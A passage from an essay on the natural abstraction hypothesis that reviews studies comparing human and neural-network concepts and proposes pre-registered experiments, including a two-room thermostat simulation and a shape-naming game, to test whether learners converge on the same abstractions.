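If a person gives food a score of 2 and redness a score of 1, the similarity is 4 for the tomato and banana, 1 for the tomato and ball, and 0 for the ball and banana. The formula predicts that this person will pick the ball about 94% of the time. If the scores are reversed, it predicts that they will pick the banana about 94% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that best predict millions of such choices, and researchers work out what each property means by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

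*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 kinds of object with 20 million choices calculated from the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Explaining people's choices required 68 properties, and explaining the network's required 70. People's properties mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is food or an animal. The network relied much more on visual properties, such as being round, green or stringy, and on properties that mixed meaning and appearance.

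The similarities between objects for people and for the network had a correlation of 0.55. Some individual properties matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. One of the network's properties seemed to mean "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while some cages and pieces of mesh scored high. In many cases, people and the network also made the same choice for different reasons. Given a tomato, a red apple and a hammer, for example, both would reject the hammer, whether they grouped the other two by food or by colour.

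The mismatch in how people and VGG-16 represent concepts is more striking because the network was trained on photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories, which pushed it towards human concepts. Four other networks also relied heavily on visual properties. The tendency was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as images.

Networks that recognise objects more accurately may not see more as people do. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre examined three measures of how well networks match the vision of people and other primates. Networks used to match better as they became more accurate, but this improvement has levelled off and in some cases reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that the most accurate networks may use visual strategies that primates don't.

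Some people who take the natural abstraction hypothesis seriously had expected a pattern like this. They thought a system's concepts would become more like ours until it reached human ability, then less so as it found better ones. That may be true, but a theory that allows the match to rise and then fall will fit almost any result unless it predicts where the turning point will be.

Language models seem to come closer to people on this task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from models about the same number of objects. They described the choices with 66 properties that people could interpret, and the objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements. The properties also matched activity patterns in brain areas that respond to particular kinds of object, such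 as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that process images as well as text made choices more like people's.

A network trained to classify images relied too much on appearance when grouping objects, while models trained on large amounts of human writing grouped them more as people do. The models most likely learned this from the writing, because people often mention tomatoes together with other food but rarely mention that tomatoes and balls are both red and round.

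### Good categories, poor examples

Some members of a category seem to people like better examples of it than others. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality, and they collected careful ratings of it in the 1970s.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three of these studies and compared them with more than 40 language models. They clustered each model's representations of the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model did better than chance, and the average score was about 0.55 using each model's best layer.

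The models did much worse on typicality, and for most of them the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. A model might group robins and penguins together as birds without representing robins as more typical birds.

This resembles the pattern among networks described earlier, where vision and language models agreed on broad categories but not on finer relationships. But the typicality result might have a technical explanation, because the correlations came from static embeddings (the fixed vectors a model assigns to words before it processes any context), and later layers may represent typicality better. People also disagree about typicality, so a model's score should be compared with how well one person's ratings predict another's, not with a perfect correlation.

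Shani and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, and that people keep extra detail because it helps them think flexibly. This seems to conflict with the finding that colour names are close to the best possible compression, but the two teams measured efficiency in different spaces. Zaslavsky and colleagues used distances that reflect human vision, while Shani and colleagues used distances in the models' own representations. Shani and colleagues also found the models' clusters with an algorithm that minimises those distances, so human categories were almost bound to look less efficient by that measure.

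Size made little difference to how well the models matched human categories. BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, equalling or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, rivalled modern language models. Human categories must therefore be easy to find in human writing, so matching them is a poor test of whether a machine has discovered the structure of the world.

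### The trouble with human data

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction (2025)* presents evidence that models can acquire human-like concepts by predicting text alone, without experience of the physical world. This is an important result about what text contains, but it is only a weak test of human-compatibility because people wrote the text.

Suppose a society has one word for birds and bats, and its writers discuss the wings and roosts of both together. A language model trained on their books would represent bats as close to birds. In another society, writers might group bats with mice, and a model trained on their books would do the same. Each model would match the people whose books it was trained on, so researchers in both societies would report that machines share human concepts, regardless of which grouping, if either, was natural.

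The same problem affects networks that learn from labelled images. It affects networks that learn from unlabelled images less severely, but it remains because people choose what to photograph and tend to put it in the middle of the frame.

One reader of Wentworth's original essay saw this as good news for alignment. Learning the concepts of English speakers helps a system predict English captions, whether or not those concepts are natural. Training on human data may therefore be enough, for many purposes, to build a machine that understands people, but it can't show that a machine without such data would arrive at the same concepts.

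When a network learns from human labels, disagreement with people is also more informative than agreement, because shared data could explain only the agreement. VGG-16, for example, learned from human labels but still groups objects differently from people. The difference must come from something else, such as the network's design, its objective or the way researchers measured its concepts.

### Learning without human examples

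A few experiments have removed at least some of the human influence. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of neural networks invent colour words without ever seeing a human colour name. One network saw a colour and sent one of 1,024 possible words, which had no meaning at first. The other network saw the word and two colours, and had to pick the colour the first network had seen.

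In all 60 successful games, the networks' systems were close to the theoretical limit that Zaslavsky and colleagues had calculated, and about as simple as human ones. The networks gave up some accuracy for simplicity. In the most difficult version of the game, the best system had a complexity of 2.5 bits and succeeded about 95% of the time. The simplest system the researchers found that always succeeded had a complexity of 5.4 bits.

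The researchers then let the networks send increasingly continuous messages instead of separate words. The systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient, so the need to communicate in separate words seems to cause much of the simplicity. This supports the intuition behind natural latents that a narrow channel favours compact summaries. It also suggests that a system that never has to communicate in words might not form such simple categories.

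Human vision still influenced the result because the networks received the colours in the same human-based space that Zaslavsky and colleagues used. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes a similar experiment with the same limitation. Researchers could remove this limitation by giving the networks raw measurements of light at many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. They could then check whether the categories still resembled ours.

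People and networks can rely on different things when they learn the same game from different experience. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), players uncovered tiles on a seven-by-seven grid, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed a simple rule, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern. Other boards had nearly the same statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles matched, but didn't follow the rule.

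People did better than the networks on boards that followed rules, and the networks did slightly better on the others. This pattern held for seven of the eight kinds of board. So a network can become good at a game full of rectangles without relying on the concept of a rectangle the way people do.

But people had seen countless rectangles before they played, while each network had seen only one kind of board. The result is therefore weak evidence against convergence between learners with equally broad experience. A fairer comparison would first train the networks on many different visual tasks where recognizing shapes helps, without any information about which shapes people have names for.

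Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for concepts that human players might not know. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. When tested on new puzzles, all four grandmasters did better than they had on the first ones.

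Wentworth predicted that even when AI systems use concepts unfamiliar to people, people will usually be able to learn them, at least until the systems have so much computing power that their concepts no longer fit in a human brain. The grandmasters' improvement fits this prediction, but four players is a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach.

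The result also supports a weaker claim than human-compatibility as Wentworth first stated it, because it shows that grandmasters can learn a machine's concepts, not that people already used them. And chess is an unusually favourable case, because people designed the game, and AlphaZero and the grandmasters play it with the same board, pieces and goal.

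## Which experiments would separate these claims from their rivals?

Most results so far fit more than one explanation. The three experiments proposed here are meant to tell such explanations apart. They combine methods from earlier studies, and any number that doesn't come from a named study is a suggestion.

### A world with known summaries

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a direct test in trained systems. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated worlds, including a maze, a rope and a pile of grains. Each network received input from its world through a ready-made vision network that stayed fixed during training. Most of these vision networks were transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older design. As training went on, the networks with transformer vision mostly grew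 more alike, as measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, while the one with ResNet vision stayed different.

The agreement usually fell early in training, when the new networks first transformed the vision networks' output, and then often rose again, so the new networks didn't simply inherit it. But the network with ResNet vision may have differed because it had learned less. It was much worse at its tasks, and pushed a block into place 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the best networks. All the predicting networks also had the same design and objective, and their vision networks had learned from photographs that people took.

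Li and colleagues compared the networks with one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that researchers don't agree on what networks' representations are converging towards. A stricter test would calculate that target before comparing the networks with it.

A simulation could have two rooms, each with twelve cells full of moving particles. A thermostat with ten equally likely settings would control the temperature of all 24 cells. The setting would be a natural latent because anyone could work it out from either room and, once they knew it, could learn nothing more about one room from the other.

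*Natural Latents* also implies how to build a control world without a natural latent. Two parts that share information have an exact natural latent only if some quantity calculated from one part always equals a quantity calculated from the other, and the parts are independent given its value. So in the control world, each cell is hot or cold at random and matches its twin in the other room 80% of the time. If a yes-or-no fact about one room is true half the time, nobody can guess it from the other room with more than 80% accuracy. The rooms still share almost as much information as before (3.34 bits, compared with 3.32), so a difference in results can't come from the rooms being more closely related in one world.

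The researchers would train 18 kinds of learner, covering every combination of the following:

- three designs: a transformer, a recurrent network, and a network of logic gates that evolves instead of learning by gradient descent
- two senses: a picture of the east room, or a record of particles hitting the west room's walls
- three objectives: predicting the other room, opening a vent when the thermostat is above three, or opening it when the thermostat is above seven.

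In the control world, the vent task depends on how many cells in the learner's own room are hot. Each learner gets its own simulated data and no human data. With 20 copies of each kind of learner in each world, the experiment uses 720 small networks.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that nearly all learners will track the thermostat setting. One rival claim is that learners keep only the distinctions their tasks require, so a learner that only has to detect settings above three won't distinguish five from nine. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses another rival claim, that gradient descent favours simple representations. If so, learners might agree even if their world has no natural latents.

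To see what information a vent-opening learner has kept, researchers would freeze it, train a new final layer on 100 examples of a different cut-off, such as five, and test it on new episodes. It would score 0 if it did no better than an untrained network, and 1 if it did as well as a network trained on that cut-off from the start. Researchers would also count the dimensions that the predicting learners use, since these learners need only about one in the first world but about twelve in the control. Finally, they would replace the activity that tracks temperature with activity from a hotter episode and check whether the learner then predicts faster particles.

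The hypothesis would pass if at least ten of the twelve kinds of vent-opening learner scored above 0.8 in the first world and at least 0.3 lower in the control, and if the predicting learners needed only one or two dimensions in the first world. Scores near zero in both worlds would favour the first rival. High scores in both worlds would suggest a bias in the learners, such as a tendency to add up every reading before applying a cut-off.

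In experiments for *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), small image networks represented shape and colour less abstractly if they started from larger random weights, and more abstractly if they had more layers. If the thermostat result also depended on such choices, researchers could conclude little from it about learners in general. They should also accept any equivalent of the thermostat's setting, such as average particle speed, because, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) explains, different hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well.

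### Evolution under twelve conditions

Simulated evolution can test how well a selection theorem predicts where a property appears. Under Nayebi's theorem, competent agents must remember whatever their bets depend on, and Nayebi expects them to develop specialised parts too. The rival view, based on Clune's results, is that parts separate only when selection penalises connections.

In this experiment, small recurrent networks bet on two streams of signals, left and right, in one of three environments:

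| Environment | Memory the theorem requires | Separate memory stores if competence is enough | Separate memory stores if a connection cost is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current signals reveal both right bets | None | No | No |
| One earlier signal decides both bets | One signal | No | No |
| Each bet depends on its own earlier signal | Two signals | Yes | Only with the cost |

The experiment pairs each environment with four selection pressures: performance alone, performance plus a connection cost, performance plus a random score, and random survival. Random survival is the null baseline for memory.

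Researchers would test memory by swapping the internal states of two copies of an agent that have different histories and checking whether their bets swap too. They would look for separate stores by searching for one group of units whose removal ruins only the left bets and another whose removal ruins only the right bets. The second environment provides the null baseline for that search, because an agent there has only one signal to store.

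The main comparison is between the runs with and without a connection cost in the third environment. Suppose researchers want a 90% chance of detecting the difference if separate stores appear in 50% of runs with the cost and 25% without it, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs they need in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.25, and 1.96 and 1.28 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 90% chance. Each condition therefore needs 10.5 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 74 runs. If a fifth of runs never produce a competent agent, researchers need 93 runs per condition, or 1,116 in all. Clune's team used 50 runs per condition, which would detect this difference about 76% of the time.

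The calculation also shows that if separate stores never appeared in 74 competent runs, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 4%.

If at least half the competent agents in the third environment had separate stores under performance alone, competence would seem to be enough to produce them. If separate stores were common with the cost but appeared in fewer than 10% of runs without it, Nayebi's expectation would be wrong, although the theorem would still hold. Rates in between would leave the question open.

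The memory prediction instead checks the experiment's instruments. Because Nayebi proved the theorem, a competent agent that seemed to have no memory would point to a fault in the experiment. Researchers can't know beforehand whether evolution will produce agents good enough for the theorem to matter. At an average regret of 0.2, for instance, the theorem allows an agent to confuse histories in up to 60% of draws, which is hardly a constraint.

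### People and machines in the same unfamiliar world

To test human-compatibility, researchers could have people and machines play the version of Guilbeault's shape game with a natural gap and a bonus for telling certain shapes apart. A computer would generate 1,500 new shapes. For half the groups, they would remove 150 neighbouring shapes to create the gap. For the other half, they would remove every tenth shape, which leaves the same number of shapes but no gap. Players would choose from 20 meaningless symbols instead of typing words, so that popular words couldn't make groups agree.

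A third of the groups would get no bonus. The others would earn double for telling apart shapes on opposite sides of a chosen point, which would be 100 or 300 shapes from the gap. Pairs of neural networks would also play every version, learning only from the shapes' pixels and the payments.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that both people and machines will put a boundary at the gap instead of following the bonus. If people agree because of human eyes or habits, human groups should agree with one another but not with the machines. Researchers would measure how often a boundary falls in the gap, and how often people and machines sort the same pairs of shapes the same way. The groups without a gap provide the null baseline for both measures.

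With 20 groups of 24 players in each of the six conditions, the experiment needs 2,880 people, preferably from countries with different languages. Because players in a group influence one another, each group counts as one observation, for a total of 120. By the same formula as before, 16 groups per condition would be enough to distinguish a condition where 80% of groups place the boundary at the gap from one where 30% do.

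Groups might also put one boundary at the gap and another at the bonus point. This wouldn't settle the question, since it fits the idea that some categories come from the world and others from people. Failure to agree on the gap would be more informative than success, because many methods of sorting shapes would find such an obvious gap. If people and machines couldn't agree even here, there would be little reason to expect them to agree about trees.

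### Fixing predictions in advance

These thresholds would not matter if the theories' supporters rejected them after seeing the results. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on a test and how to interpret its results. The Cogitate Consortium tried this with two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters think the relevant interactions happen mainly at the back of the brain.

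Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers began planning in 2018. Their protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), specified which results would support each theory, which would count against it, and which would be inconclusive because of the methods' limits. They also chose a sample large enough to give a better than 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

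In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did so only briefly. Each theory also passed some tests, and the consortium gave no overall verdict.

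The study therefore exposed specific failures without settling which theory was better. Both sides disputed how much the failures mattered. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed out that only 12 electrodes inside the brain covered the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that the data confirmed several of their predictions, but that the study couldn't test the most central ones, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. The protocol included a second experiment in which people would miss some of the pictures. The consortium was still analysing its second experiment when the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* appeared.

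Outsiders objected too. The New York Times (2025) reported that one of the paper's reviewers thought the consortium hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain each prediction applied. Another psychologist said other theories could have made the same predictions. An open letter criticising both the experiment and integrated information theory drew 124 signatures.

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, not the theory's mathematical core, so a theorist could change the location and keep the core. A defender of a selection theorem can likewise always replace a bridging assumption after a failed test, so the agreement has to cover the bridging assumptions as well as the predictions.

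### Who would have to agree

The obvious participants in the two-room experiment are Wentworth and Lorell, a critic such as Maxwell, and a neutral team to train the networks. They would have to decide whether "above three" counts as a different abstraction from the full thermostat setting. If Wentworth considered it a coarser form of the same abstraction, the vent-opening learners couldn't test his claim. Nayebi and someone from Clune's team would have to agree on what counts as a separate memory store.

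In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a newer collaboration on three theories of consciousness, which has two useful rules. Theorists state how confident they are in each prediction, and the leaders of all three theories must approve any change to the protocol. Robinson and colleagues also warn that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each theory.

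That is a serious risk here, because Wentworth could say that thermostats were never in doubt and that the interesting cases are trees and people. Each participant should therefore write down beforehand how much each possible result would change their belief in the general claim. If every answer is "hardly at all", there is little point in running the experiment.

Even this may not persuade the participants. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, recall that the presenters of Cogitate's results quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that "no one changes their mind". Written commitments would still help other people judge the evidence.

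### Cost and scale

Cogitate took seven years from the first meeting to publication. The simulations would be much quicker. Training the 720 networks on one graphics processor would take five days if each took ten minutes. The 1,116 evolutionary runs would take less than a day on a 64-core machine if each took an hour. Payments to players in the shape game would total at most $28,800 before bonuses if each played 100 rounds at ten cents per correct guess. Reaching agreement would probably take longer than the computing, but a participant who disputed a simulation could change it and have a new result within a week.

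The experiments are cheap because they use tiny worlds, but they would be harder to run on the most capable AI systems. Nobody can calculate the natural latents of the real world, and these systems have learned from much of the same human writing. Few developers could afford to train 20 copies of one, and outsiders often can't inspect them.

Researchers could approach real systems in stages. After the two rooms, they could use simulated ropes and grains like those of Li and colleagues, where they could at least estimate the summaries. They could then use data from telescopes or weather stations, with no human descriptions. At each stage, they would predict the next result before training the next networks. They should vary the size of the network and the richness of the world separately. If larger networks tracked the summaries better but networks in richer worlds tracked them worse, results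 from toy worlds would be a poor guide to frontier systems.

Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model on records from an invented world with known summaries, using meaningless names for all the quantities, and do the same with a control world. The model would already know human concepts such as temperature, so success wouldn't show that it could have discovered them alone. But if it did no better at finding the summary in the first world than at finding a false one in the control, the hypothesis would have failed an easy test on the kind of system that alignment researchers care about most.
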